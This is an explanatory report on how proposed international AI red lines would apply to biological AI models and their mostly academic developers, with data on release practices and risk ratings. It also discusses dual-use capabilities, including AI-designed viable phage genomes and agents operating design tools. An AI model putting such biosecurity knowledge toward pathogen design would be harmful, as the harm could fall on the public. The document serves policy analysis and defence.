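# AI red lines and the university, open-source and small-team developers of biological AI models

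## What are biological AI models, and what would an AI red line forbid?

Biological AI models are machine-learning systems trained mainly on biological data, such as protein, DNA and RNA sequences, three-dimensional molecular structures and laboratory measurements. They predict the structure or function of molecules, and some design new ones. Researchers use them to develop drugs and vaccines, improve industrial enzymes and study disease. An AI red line is a use or behaviour of AI that an international agreement would forbid outright, and helping to make biological weapons is a common candidate. Most proposals for red lines grew out of concern about the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, but biological models are a different kind of software, mostly built by different people.

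### What goes in and what comes out

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty common kinds, so biologists can write a protein as a string of letters. A protein language model learns from millions of these strings. In one common design, the training software hides some of the letters, the model assigns a probability to each possible letter in the gap, and the software adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the correct letter. After enough rounds, those numbers capture regularities that evolution left in the sequences, such as which positions in a protein tolerate change.

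Suppose an engineer wants to improve an enzyme for laundry detergent and is thinking of swapping the amino acid serine, at one position, for proline. She gives the model the enzyme's sequence with that position hidden and reads off the probabilities. The usual score compares the two candidates:

score = ln p(new amino acid) − ln p(original amino acid)

In a made-up example, the model gives serine a probability of 0.30 and proline 0.003, so the score is ln(0.003/0.30), or about −4.6. Proline is a hundred times less likely than serine at that position, so she would probably drop the idea. A score near zero would make the swap worth trying. The score measures how plausible the altered protein looks compared with natural ones, which is only loosely related to how well it removes stains in cold water, so she would still have to make the variant and test it.

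A model that scores mutations can also be used for design, since its user can score ten thousand and keep the best. Other models propose new molecules directly, without this search. The term "biological design tool" fits a model that proposes new molecules, sequences or genomes, though usage varies. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) applies it both to RFdiffusion, which designs proteins, and to AlphaFold2, which predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. Both kinds of model output a file, and turning that file into a physical molecule usually means ordering DNA from a supplier. Some suppliers check both the sequence and the customer, a practice known as synthesis screening.

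Most of this work has nothing to do with weapons. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a paper for the nuclear and biological security non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, Carter and Butchello (2026) stress that many biological tools add little to biosecurity risk. Their example of one that might add more is a tool that estimates how deadly an emerging virus is or how easily it spreads. Vaccine developers want that information, and so would someone trying to design a worse variant. Legitimate research whose results could also cause harm is called dual-use research.

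### How a biological model differs from a chatbot

A chatbot runs on a large language model trained on an enormous and varied body of text. It takes questions and answers them in ordinary language, so it can explain a concept, draft a plan or help with a failed experiment. The protein model in the laundry example only takes a sequence and returns a number, which is of little use to a person who doesn't already know which sequence to enter or what to do with the number. A biological model therefore mostly extends what a trained scientist can do, rather than supplying knowledge the user lacks, as a chatbot can.

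The separation between language models and biological tools isn't complete. Some of the experts Carter and Butchello interviewed already worried about language models and other automated "bots" operating biological tools, and a chatbot that runs such a tool reduces the training its user needs.

The two kinds of model also differ in size and cost. Moulange and colleagues compared RoseTTAFold, a popular open-source program for predicting protein structures, with GPT-4, then the most capable language model. RoseTTAFold has 130 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Training it took four weeks on eight graphics processors and at most 3.7 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, which would have cost about $10,000 at 2023 prices. GPT-4 reportedly had about 1.8 trillion parameters and cost some $63 million to train. Both kinds of model have grown since, so these figures are more useful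 for showing the gap between them than their current sizes. A research group can cover RoseTTAFold's training cost with an ordinary grant, but only a few companies can afford GPT-4's. Companies that train the largest general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are usually called frontier developers. Google DeepMind has built both kinds of model, since it also developed AlphaFold.

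### Code, training data and weights

A finished model has several parts, and a developer can release some and keep the rest. That choice determines what other people can do with the model.

The code sets out the model's architecture and algorithms. Carter and Butchello note that code alone may be enough for journal reviewers to judge what is new in a piece of work. But it can't score a mutation until someone trains the model on data.

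A competent person who has the code, the training data and enough computing power can train a model that performs as well as the original. If training is very expensive, a developer can publish both the code and the data without giving most people the model, but a training cost of $10,000 would stop far fewer people. Developers can also keep the data private, or train the model without the sequences of dangerous organisms so that it performs poorly on them. Biosecurity researchers call leaving out these sequences data exclusion.

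The weights are the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone who has both the weights and the code has the finished model, and can run it on their own machines, alter it and share it without being monitored. One way to alter it is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. The detergent engineer might fine-tune a general protein model on a few hundred measurements of her own enzyme and get much better scores for it. Fine-tuning costs far less than training from scratch, and is a large part of why scientists value open models. Recipients can also alter the model to remove any safeguard the developer built in.

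An open-weight release puts a model's weights where anyone can download them, often on a model hub (a website that hosts models, such as Hugging Face). Carter and Butchello point out that such a release is in practice permanent, because the developer cannot recall copies people already have. Many life scientists reserve the phrase "open source" for a model whose code, data and weights are all public.

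The main alternative is access through an application programming interface, or API. The user sends a sequence to a server run by the developer or a host, and the server sends back the result. Because the weights stay there, the developer can see what people are using the model for, keep the safeguards in place and cut off a user's access. Managed access combines these options, with release only to users who meet stated criteria, which are stricter for riskier models. Google DeepMind uses a mixed arrangement for AlphaFold 3, letting anyone use a version of it online and letting researchers with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation download the weights.

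### What a red line is

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, the campaign that made the phrase familiar, defines red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours of AI that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the campaign on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. The launch announcement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), listed more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations in support. The campaign now lists over 300 people and 90 organisations. Its supporters include Jennifer Doudna, who co-developed the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9, and the Harvard geneticist George Church.

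The signatories urge governments to agree on red lines and have them operating, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. They want the agreement to build on companies' existing promises and make "all advanced AI providers" accountable to shared thresholds. The campaign cites three frontier developers' safety frameworks as examples of red lines in practice: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In such a framework, a company names dangerous capabilities in advance and says what it will do if a model reaches them. The campaign would harmonise and strengthen those definitions across companies. National regulators would then license advanced systems, and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency might verify compliance.

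An essay on the OECD's AI policy website, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, separates bans on what people do with AI from bans on what an AI system does. A ban on using AI for mass surveillance applies to whoever operates the system, even if the system is capable of surveillance. A ban on a system's behaviour applies to the designer, who must build the system so that it never behaves that way, even when instructed to. The essay puts biological weapons in the second group. Under that ban, a system must refuse every request for help with weaponisation and must never give an unauthorised user detailed and usable assistance.

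That rule suits a chatbot, which receives requests in words and can be trained to decline some of them. It is much harder to apply to a protein model. The detergent engineer's input doesn't include her reason for wanting the score, and a vaccine laboratory and a would-be attacker could submit the same sequence. A developer who keeps the model behind an API can give "unauthorised user" some meaning by checking the sequences and the customers, but neither check is possible once the weights are published.

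The essay would also require developers to show, before deployment, that their systems will not cross the red line. It acknowledges that the makers of today's large language models probably couldn't do this. A university group with an open-weight model would have to show it even for versions that strangers later create by fine-tuning the model.

The Global Call offers its own wording for a red line on weapons, as an example that it doesn't formally endorse. That wording would ban deploying any AI system that would "facilitate" work on weapons of mass destruction or that conflicts with the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. For biology, "facilitate" and "deploying" both need clearer definitions. Read broadly, "facilitate" covers the virus-assessment tool that vaccine developers want. "Deploying" naturally describes a company running a service, but it is unclear whether a doctoral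 student who uploads weights to a hub is deploying anything.

### What governments have done with the deadline

Reports from the autumn's diplomatic meetings, up to 24 November 2026, show much activity but no agreement on red lines. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's September debate, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

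On 21 September, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 22 leaders endorsed mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluation, shared reporting of serious incidents, and study of a new UN institution that would convene states when a model crosses a defined capability threshold. The statement is not binding and does not specify the thresholds, and neither the United States nor China signed it.

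The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) followed on 9 November. Its signatories commit to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It lists the Finnish-Norwegian call and the safety commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024 among the initiatives that contributed to it, but not the Global Call. Six countries and ten companies signed at first. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that it contains no shared risk limits, which are what red lines consist of. CeSIA, one of the Global Call's organisers, complained that it has no real force. Hugging Face, which hosts other people's models, is among the signatories, but the commitment on evaluation concerns frontier models.

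The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that the United States opposes global governance of AI as such, while China favours a framework within the UN. This disagreement is an obstacle to international red lines, though the two countries did agree in September on a hotline for high-risk AI incidents. Talks on autonomous weapons, another of the Global Call's example red lines, suggest that such agreements are usually slow. On 21 November, states in Geneva extended those talks for two more years without committing to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

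Two days later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risk within the next year, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that the summit itself made a more modest appeal, calling on states to *begin discussions*. With about five weeks left, an operational and enforceable agreement by 31 December looks out of reach. The campaign had also described a lesser outcome for the end of 2026, a General Assembly resolution or ministerial statement that would open negotiations, which is still possible in theory.

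The drafters of any agreement will have to decide which people or organisations it binds. So far they have focused on frontier developers. The Finnish-Norwegian and Paris texts both concern frontier models, and in his speech to the Security Council on 24 November, Guterres called for common baselines for frontier systems and for accountability from the companies that build them, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. Concern about biological weapons is part of the reason for these efforts, but university laboratories, research institutes and small companies in many countries build most biological AI models, often with no safety framework for an agreement to build on. Some existing rules leave them out by design, through a research exemption or a compute threshold that covers only models trained with more than a stated number of operations.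 Moulange and colleagues noted in 2023 that a regulator can easily identify the handful of companies able to train a model like GPT-4, but that tracking everyone who trains a protein model would take far more time and money.

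## Who builds biological AI models, and how are they released?

University groups build most of the biological AI models that reach publication, with research institutes second and companies third. The best evidence is a database that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, released in February 2026 alongside *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, by David Atanasov, Niccolò Zanichelli and Jean-Stanislas Denain. The database lists 1,196 models released since about September 2024. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, commissioned the work. A smaller Epoch dataset, which Villalobos and Atanasov described in *Announcing our expanded biology AI coverage* (2025), held about 360 models and was weighted towards the largest and most influential. The new one includes much more of the work of ordinary laboratories.

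### How Epoch AI counted them

Epoch found roughly 34,000 candidate papers by searching two academic indexes, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and the chemistry preprint server ChemRxiv. It used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to label each paper "yes", "no" or "maybe" for whether its title and abstract described training a relevant model. Epoch kept the "maybe" papers because it considered losing a relevant paper worse than screening an irrelevant one. After a second round of AI screening on the full texts, Epoch used another language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, to extract each model's size, training data, availability and other details, and required a verbatim quotation from the paper to support each entry.

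Epoch's staff then reviewed 72 "notable" models by hand. For the other 1,124, they checked any safeguards the AI had found but left its other entries unchanged. Some of those entries are probably wrong. The errors matter little for a broad finding, such as that universities dominate, but they matter more for small percentages.

The database has some gaps and some double counting. Epoch couldn't download 643 papers automatically. Its staff fetched 478 by hand and left out the other 165, which were behind paywalls. A paper that presents small, medium and large versions of a model can produce three entries, so there are fewer development teams than models.

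Tools for engineering proteins or designing small molecules, such as drug candidates, make up about half the entries. Tools for modifying genes and genomes account for another 13%. Models that predict the properties of pathogens, such as how easily a virus spreads, are a smaller group, though Epoch considers them particularly relevant to biosecurity. The database also includes the frontier developers' large language models and AI "research agents" that plan experiments or review literature, though neither is a biological AI model in the usual sense.

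### Universities, companies and countries

The ranking is different among the 72 notable models, where corporations are far more prominent than in the full database. Epoch concludes that academic laboratories produce the most models, but the most impactful ones tend to come from industry.

That conclusion needs some caution because the notable group includes frontier language models. Epoch's percentages on safeguards imply that the database contains a little over twenty of them, and if most count as notable, they could make up more than a quarter of the group. The criteria also favor well-known models. A model qualifies if its paper appeared in *Nature* or *Science* or has over 100 citations, if its code has more than 1,000 stars on the software-sharing site GitHub, or if a well-known person or group built it. Excluding the language models would shrink the corporate lead but might not eliminate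 it, since Google DeepMind and other companies have also built some of the best-known biological models.

The United States and China together built most of the models. The United Kingdom, Canada, Germany and Switzerland come next, with far fewer, and many other countries built a few each. The American share is larger among the notable models.

Many teams are also international. Of the 865 models for which Epoch has data on organisations, 249 (29%) involve organisations from more than one country. The true share is probably higher, because Epoch assigns each organisation to the country of its headquarters. If a Beijing company's California office works with a university in Beijing, the collaboration is counted as purely Chinese.

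Epoch has institution and country data for only about 72% of its models, and even for those, a paper's list of affiliations can omit a contributor. Epoch treats these figures as broad patterns. Universities would still dominate unless the missing 28% were very different from the rest.

The models that companies never publish are a bigger uncertainty. Epoch says it has limited insight into the models that biotech and pharmaceutical firms build for their own use, so universities dominate published models but may not dominate all models. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (2026) reported in its spring *AIxBio Horizon Scan* that a growing number of companies offer biological design through websites or APIs. It noted that limiting access this way may prevent some misuse, but may also leave policymakers knowing less about what the models can do.

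### What developers release

Epoch records separately whether a developer has released the code, the data and the weights, and one model can fall into several categories.

| What is available | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Code for running the model | 58% |
| Training data | 46% |
| Code for training the model | 28% |
| Weights | 23% |
| API access only | 3.8% |

Open weights are less common among biological AI models than other widely cited figures might suggest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts, cites a study in which 61.5% of the biological tools with high potential for misuse were fully open source. These tools made up 23% of the high-performing tools in the study, so about 14% of the high-performing tools were both high-risk and fully open. The 61.5% figure is important for judging danger, but it doesn't measure how open the whole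 field is.

Well-known models are also more open than typical ones. *Biological Foundation Models* (2026), one person's online index of large reusable models and related resources, marks 228 of its 323 entries (71%) as having open code and weights, though its compiler describes these labels as best-effort. Researchers are more likely to hear about a model they can download, and an index made to help them choose one will favour such models. Epoch's database also includes hundreds of models that few people outside the original laboratory have run.

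Epoch's 23% may be too low. Gemini could mark a model's weights as open only if the paper explicitly said they were, so Epoch's method would probably miss weights uploaded after the paper appeared.

Even when a model's weights are unavailable, a competent outsider with the code and training data can often train an equivalent model. Most models in Epoch's database have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, and the computing needed to train one near the size of RoseTTAFold would be cheap.

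Code for running a model shows its architecture, but retraining it also requires knowing how the developers prepared the data and adjusted the weights. Without the training code, a group must reconstruct those steps from the paper, which takes skill and may not fully succeed. Epoch doesn't report what share of models have both open training code and open data, but it can't exceed the 28% that have open training code. A skilled group could also rebuild some models whose training code isn't open.

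Many developers start from the same public data collections, so a lack of private data is not always much of an obstacle either. Of the 1,009 models with information on training data, 159 used the Protein Data Bank, a collection of experimentally determined structures, 93 used UniProt, a database of protein sequences, and 69 used ChEMBL, which is useful for drug design. The next most common source, GISAID, holds influenza and coronavirus sequences and was used by 38 models, mostly ones about pathogens.

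Developers probably seldom withhold weights to prevent misuse, since only 3.2% of all the models have any documented safeguard. A laboratory may not have bothered to upload its weights, or may hope to sell access to them.

### The models that other models build on

About one in five models in the database (253 of 1,196) are fine-tuned versions of an earlier model. The most common base is ESM-2, a protein language model that researchers at Meta trained on millions of protein sequences. Developers built 58 of the 253 models on it, counting all its sizes together. ProtBERT, another protein language model, is the base for 15. AlphaFold2 and ProtGPT2, which generates new protein sequences, are the base for 7 each.

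These numbers probably understate how much the field relies on ESM-2. Epoch counts a model as fine-tuned only if its developer changed the base model's weights. Biologists also run sequences through an unaltered ESM-2 and feed the output into small models of their own. Epoch's definition excludes these models, though they depend on ESM-2 just as much.

The developer of a popular base model makes choices that affect many other laboratories. If that developer leaves certain viruses out of the training data, everyone who builds on the model starts with the same gap, whether or not they have thought about biosecurity. Regulators might influence hundreds of models through an agreement with the makers of the most popular base models, but the agreement would not reach most of the field. ESM-2 accounts for less than a quarter of the fine-tuned models and about 5% of the whole database, and Epoch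 identified no base model for nearly four-fifths of the entries.

### Four developers

**The Evo 2 team.** Evo 2 is a model that analyses and generates DNA. A team centred on the Arc Institute, an independent non-profit in Palo Alto, California, released it in February 2025. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, lists 52 authors. They come from Arc, Stanford, Columbia, two University of California campuses, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the AI start-ups Liquid AI and Goodfire, and a few worked independently. One author, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, contributed during a sabbatical. The larger version of the model has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters (base pairs). Training took several months on more than 2,000 NVIDIA H100 processors, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the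 genetic code* (2025). Few university laboratories could obtain that much hardware without a partner such as NVIDIA. The team released the model's weights, the code for training and running it, and the dataset under an open-source licence. It had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the dataset.

**The Baker laboratory.** David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, directs the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington. In December 2025 his laboratory released RFdiffusion3, which designs proteins that bind to DNA, other proteins or small molecules. HyperAI's *How RFdiffusion3 Achieves a Generative Breakthrough in Full‑Atom Protein Design* puts the model at 168 million parameters, less than half a percent of Evo 2's 40 billion. The Institute for Protein Design's *RFdiffusion3 now available* (2025) lists mostly private funders, including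 Microsoft, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute and Open Philanthropy, but also the US government's National Institutes of Health. The laboratory published the weights and training code through Rosetta Commons, a network of laboratories that maintains shared software for modelling molecules. The laboratory especially values the training code, which lets other scientists add their own data and extend what the model can do. Baker wants researchers "from São Paulo to Nairobi" to have the same code as his own group. *Accelerating Biomolecular Modeling with AtomWorks and RF3* describes another of the laboratory's models, RosettaFold3, whose developers also released the training data.

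**EvolutionaryScale, now part of Biohub.** Alexander Rives, who started and led the ESM project, founded EvolutionaryScale with other former Meta researchers to continue it as a public-benefit company. The company launched in June 2024 with $142 million from investors including Amazon and NVIDIA's venture arm (McKay, *EvolutionaryScale Emerges from Stealth with ESM3, the Largest Protein Language Model*). Its model ESM3 has 98 billion parameters and was trained on 2.78 billion proteins, according to the company profile *EvolutionaryScale*. Fortune (2024) reported that academics could use open versions for free and that the company planned a commercial version for other customers. In November 2025 the team moved to Biohub, a non-profit research organisation founded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, and Rives became its head of science. The company profile calls this an acquisition, while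 *Gunderson Client EvolutionaryScale Team Joins Biohub in Strategic Transaction*, by the company's law firm Gunderson Dettmer, calls it a "strategic transaction". Biohub (2026) has since released a new protein language model, ESMC, and ESMFold2, which predicts structures and helps design proteins that bind to a chosen target. Both are free to use, and Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026) describes the updated models as open source. Much the same group has worked for a large technology company, a start-up and a non-profit, so a rule that depended on the type of institution could have treated it differently each time.

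**BioMap and Tsinghua University.** Robin Li, co-founder of the Chinese technology company Baidu, and the investor Liu Wei founded BioMap in 2020, according to China Daily (2026). By March 2026 it had raised more than $200 million from venture capital firms, Baidu and a Hong Kong government fund, according to the Chinese business reporter 唐 (2026) in *AI制药冲刺IPO 百图生科秘密递表港交所*. BioMap and Tsinghua University in Beijing developed *xTrimoPGLM* (2024), a protein language model with 100 billion parameters. At least one author worked on it as an intern at BioMap's research arm in California. BioMap put smaller models of 1 to 10 billion parameters on Hugging Face, along with a version of the full model compressed to four bits per weight so that it needs far less memory. The compressed version performed almost as well as the original in the company's own tests, reported in BioMap's *xTrimoPGLM-1B-MLM*.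 Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts sequences it hasn't seen, rose from 6.7 to 6.8 on one test set and from 10.7 to 10.8 on a harder one.

BioMap has since built larger models for its commercial drug-discovery platform. Il Sole 24 Ore's *La sfida cinese ad Alphafold si chiama BioMap* (2026) describes a version with more than 210 billion parameters and proprietary training data, and 唐 put the latest at 268 billion. The company claims that its models beat AlphaFold 3 at predicting how antibodies bind to their targets, but Il Sole 24 Ore found no peer-reviewed data to support this. Epoch's February report named the 100-billion-parameter model as one of the largest in biology, although BioMap already had one more than twice that size. A database compiled from scientific papers will tend to miss models that companies describe mainly to customers, investors and reporters.

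## How much danger do these models pose?

Most biological AI models pose little danger, and specialists disagree about the rest. Some tools can predict or design properties that would matter to someone making a weapon, and several are free to download. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), reports that no published study has taken a new human pathogen from AI design to a successful laboratory test.

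Part of the disagreement comes from running two questions together. A model might help an expert make something worse than the expert could have made without it, which biosecurity researchers call raising the ceiling of harm. Or it might help people with little training do what only experts could do before, which they call lowering the barrier. Chatbots mostly prompt the second worry. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* argues that some biological tools belong with the first: they may do little for a novice, but could advance the science far enough to make deadlier attacks possible. (GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, is a non-profit research organisation.)

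### The Global Risk Index

The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools is the most systematic attempt to rate individual tools. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe published it in September 2025. Zakaria (2026) explains the method in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a set of slides from RAND Europe. The team defined eight categories of tools, including protein engineering, prediction of pathogen properties, and the design of viral vectors (viruses altered to carry genes into cells). The team found 890 tools in the scientific literature, another 196 by asking experts, and 45 through targeted searches. The total was 1,131 tools from 76 countries, though Chan and colleagues give it as 1,107. The team judged that 367 of the tools might have frontier capabilities and chose 57 of those to assess, aiming for a mix of tasks, technical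 designs and possible misuses.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* assessed each tool's misuse-relevant capability (how far its functions could help someone cause harm) and its maturity and availability (how ready it is for use and how easily people can get it). It combined these into a composite score and sorted the tools into three bands. Thirteen tools (23%) were rated Red, for which the report recommends action, and 15 (26%) were rated Amber, which calls for case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. According to the report, several of the Red tools have capabilities such as predicting which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity.

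The index is also the source of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s figure that 61.5% of high-risk tools are fully open source. That is eight of the 13 tools rated Red. Eight freely available high-risk tools may well be a serious matter, but the percentage looks more precise than it is. If one of the eight had a restrictive licence, the figure would be 54%.

The percentage also partly reflects the scoring. Availability counts towards the composite score, so an open tool should score higher than an identical closed one, and open tools are likely to be common in the Red band. Chan and colleagues quote a more informative result, that the assessors found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its accessibility. Developers in the sample were apparently no more likely to hold back a tool that could do more harm. About 82% of the 57 tools had at least one open component.

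The 57 tools are not a random sample, so we can't conclude that 23% of all biological AI tools are dangerous. Dividing 13 by 1,131 would also be wrong, because the team never scored the other thousand or so. Outsiders can't check the ratings because the public version of the index doesn't name the tools. In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, a paper from a weekend hackathon, Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues (2026) say they think the names were withheld deliberately, to avoid showing attackers which tools to use. That precaution is reasonable, but it means that a university group can't look up whether its own model is Red. Manlangit and colleagues add that protein engineering has more tools in need of immediate action than any other category.

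A Red rating is best read as a reason to examine a tool more closely. Zakaria recommends urgent hands-on evaluation of the priority tools, including red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful results. She also recommends adding threat modelling and cost-benefit analysis to future assessments. Without these, a government can't use the index to judge how likely an attack is or how much useful research a restriction would prevent.

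The ratings will also go out of date quickly. Chan and colleagues note that developers released almost as many tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years, and most of the 57 finalists were less than 18 months old when the team did its research. RAND is building the Risk Index Observatory, which is meant to keep the ratings current. Automated web searches would eventually find new tools, and a specialised language model would read their technical descriptions and help sort them for expert review. RAND plans to publish summaries on a public website and reserve the detailed assessments for trusted governments. It is also designing a calculator that estimates a model's risk from its characteristics and the developer's release plans. This may be the only assessment available to a small laboratory without a biosecurity specialist, though it is not meant to certify that a model is safe.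 Ratings like these could also inform decisions about who gets access to a model.

### Sixteen working viruses

The index rates what tools appear able to do. A laboratory experiment with the Evo models gives more direct evidence about one capability, designing a whole viral genome. *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, *Science*, August 2026) describes how researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute designed new bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria.

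The team started from ΦX174, a small phage that infects the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Its genome was the first DNA genome sequenced, in 1977, and biologists know it so well that the team could easily tell how new the models' changes were. The researchers fine-tuned Evo 1 and Evo 2 and used them to generate complete genomes with the same general layout. According to CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society, they synthesised nearly 300 of the designs and recovered 16 viable viruses, a success rate of just over 5%.

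Asimov Press' *AI-Designed Phages* reports that some of the 16 AI-designed phages infected *E. coli* as well as the natural phage, ΦX174, or better. King and colleagues confirmed with an electron microscope that one of them packages its DNA with a protein only distantly related to the natural version. A mixture of several new phages also cleared bacteria that had evolved resistance to ΦX174, while a comparable mixture of natural phages did not. Doctors might one day use such mixtures against infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

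These viruses can't infect people. A phage binds to surface structures on bacteria that human cells don't have, and it needs the bacterium's machinery to copy itself. Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* reports that the developers also left viral pathogens out of the models' training data as a further precaution.

The experiment is still relevant to human viruses. Most earlier successes in biological design involved single genes or small groups of them. A whole genome is harder to design because its parts all have to work together, and one wrong mutation can make even a very simple genome useless. The experiment showed that language models can produce working genomes for viruses of this kind, where a sceptic could reasonably have expected plausible strings of DNA that did nothing. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* describes the resulting concern that someone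 might try a similar approach on small viruses with pandemic potential. The fine-tuned phage models are free to download from Hugging Face, although a person would need the right data and a good deal of skill to adapt the approach to another virus.

A human pathogen would probably be much harder to create, for several reasons. The researchers had an exceptionally well-understood template, and the number of designs that a team must build and test rises steeply as genomes get longer. They could also test their phages quickly and safely by checking whether they killed bacteria in a dish, but no dish test can show whether a new virus would spread from person to person. Chan and colleagues point out that a dangerous pathogen would probably need several further traits, such as the ability to spread and to evade the immune system, and that a sequence's novelty is not evidence that it has any of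 them. They also cite work by Black and colleagues in which Evo 2's viable phages stayed close to known sequences. This is only modestly reassuring, because a close relative of a dangerous virus may also be dangerous.

### The case for a smaller risk

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the available scientific evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biological weapons. The paper objects to treating a model's performance on a biology test as a measure of danger. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and must then deploy the weapon, so the paper calls for researchers to analyse all of these steps. It does, however, recommend paying more attention to models built specifically for biology.

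GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* takes such an approach, with a model that breaks bioterrorism into stages and uses six parameters. In simplified form, the calculation looks like this:

expected deaths = groups with the means and intent × chance of technical success × chance of operational success × average deaths per successful attack

The last term depends heavily on whether an attack grows into an epidemic. Lowering the barrier would increase the number of capable groups or their chance of technical success, while raising the ceiling would mainly increase the deaths from an attack that succeeds. Because the terms multiply, a small value for any one of them keeps the total small. If a group has a one-in-a-hundred chance of producing an agent because none of its members can do the laboratory work, a better design on a computer may barely change that chance.

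Some experimental evidence suggests that laboratory skill is a real obstacle. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to virus research. Those with access to language models from mid-2025 did not complete significantly more of the tasks, though they got modestly further on some intermediate steps. In a different study, of work done entirely on computers, novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Together, the results suggest that AI helps much more with thinking and analysis than with handling cells and liquids. But both studies tested language models, so neither measures what a specialised biological model adds, and stronger chatbots have appeared since the laboratory trial. Chan and colleagues also cite a later analysis, which argues that people overstate the barrier of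 hands-on knowledge and that current frontier models can guide a user accurately through difficult virus work, though this doesn't establish that a novice could carry out the guidance.

The models also have too little data on what molecules do. Public databases hold enormous numbers of sequences and many structures, but far fewer measurements of function. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* identifies this shortage as a current barrier to more capable models. To predict reliably how a mutation changes a virus's behaviour, a model would probably need many laboratory measurements of similar viruses, and these measurements are slow and expensive to collect.

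In its spring review, NTI reported that biological foundation models, which are large and reusable, still do poorly on cases unlike their training data, especially on the effects of mutations in viruses. Experts described the period as one of continued refinement. The review also found that tools built for one purpose still outperform large foundation models on specific tasks. The most capable tool for a worrying task may therefore be a small model from an ordinary laboratory, which a regulator who watches only the largest models would miss.

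Even a good prediction does not guarantee a working organism. *From prompts to genomes* distinguishes a fluent sequence, which looks like natural DNA, from a feasible one, which can do everything an organism needs to do. A viral genome has to copy itself, fit inside its shell and work within a particular host. Most of the phage designs failed, even though experts did the work.

### Agents that operate the tools

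Much of the sceptical case rests on obstacles that AI might reduce. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body of frontier AI developers, examines what happens when an AI agent runs biological tools for someone. An agent here is a system built on a language model that can plan, use other software and carry out tasks with many steps.

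Using an advanced biological tool usually requires knowing which one suits the problem, preparing the input in the right format, typing commands, writing scripts to connect one program to another and making sense of the output. An agent could do most of this. The engineer with the laundry enzyme could ask in plain English for a version that works in cold water, and the agent would choose a protein model, score the mutations and explain the results. Someone who wanted to cause harm could use the agent in the same way. As the Forum observes, the agent wouldn't have to advance biology to do this. It would only have to make existing tools usable by people who couldn't have operated them.

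There is evidence that agents can already do parts of this job. The Forum cites a RAND evaluation from June 2026 in which agents managed the first steps of selecting and operating several biological tools. Chan and colleagues describe CRISPR-GPT, a system of cooperating agents that helped junior researchers plan and carry out successful gene-editing experiments. They also report that Claude, Anthropic's language model, independently designed new proteins that bound to their targets in laboratory tests. In another study, an OpenAI model wrote scripts for a liquid-handling robot, which assembled DNA correctly in three experiments. Such robots, including those in "cloud laboratories" that researchers rent remotely, could reduce the need for manual skill and produce some of the functional data that biological models lack.

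All of these were legitimate experiments by people with access to proper laboratories, and the Forum describes its concerns as preliminary. Nobody has shown that an agent could take a novice through the whole chain. But because GovAI's model multiplies the chances of success at each step, improvements at each step multiply too. If an agent raised the chance of success by half at each of three steps, the overall chance would more than triple (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4), although the help at any single step might look unimpressive in a test. This is a good reason to test agents and biological tools together, as the Forum recommends.

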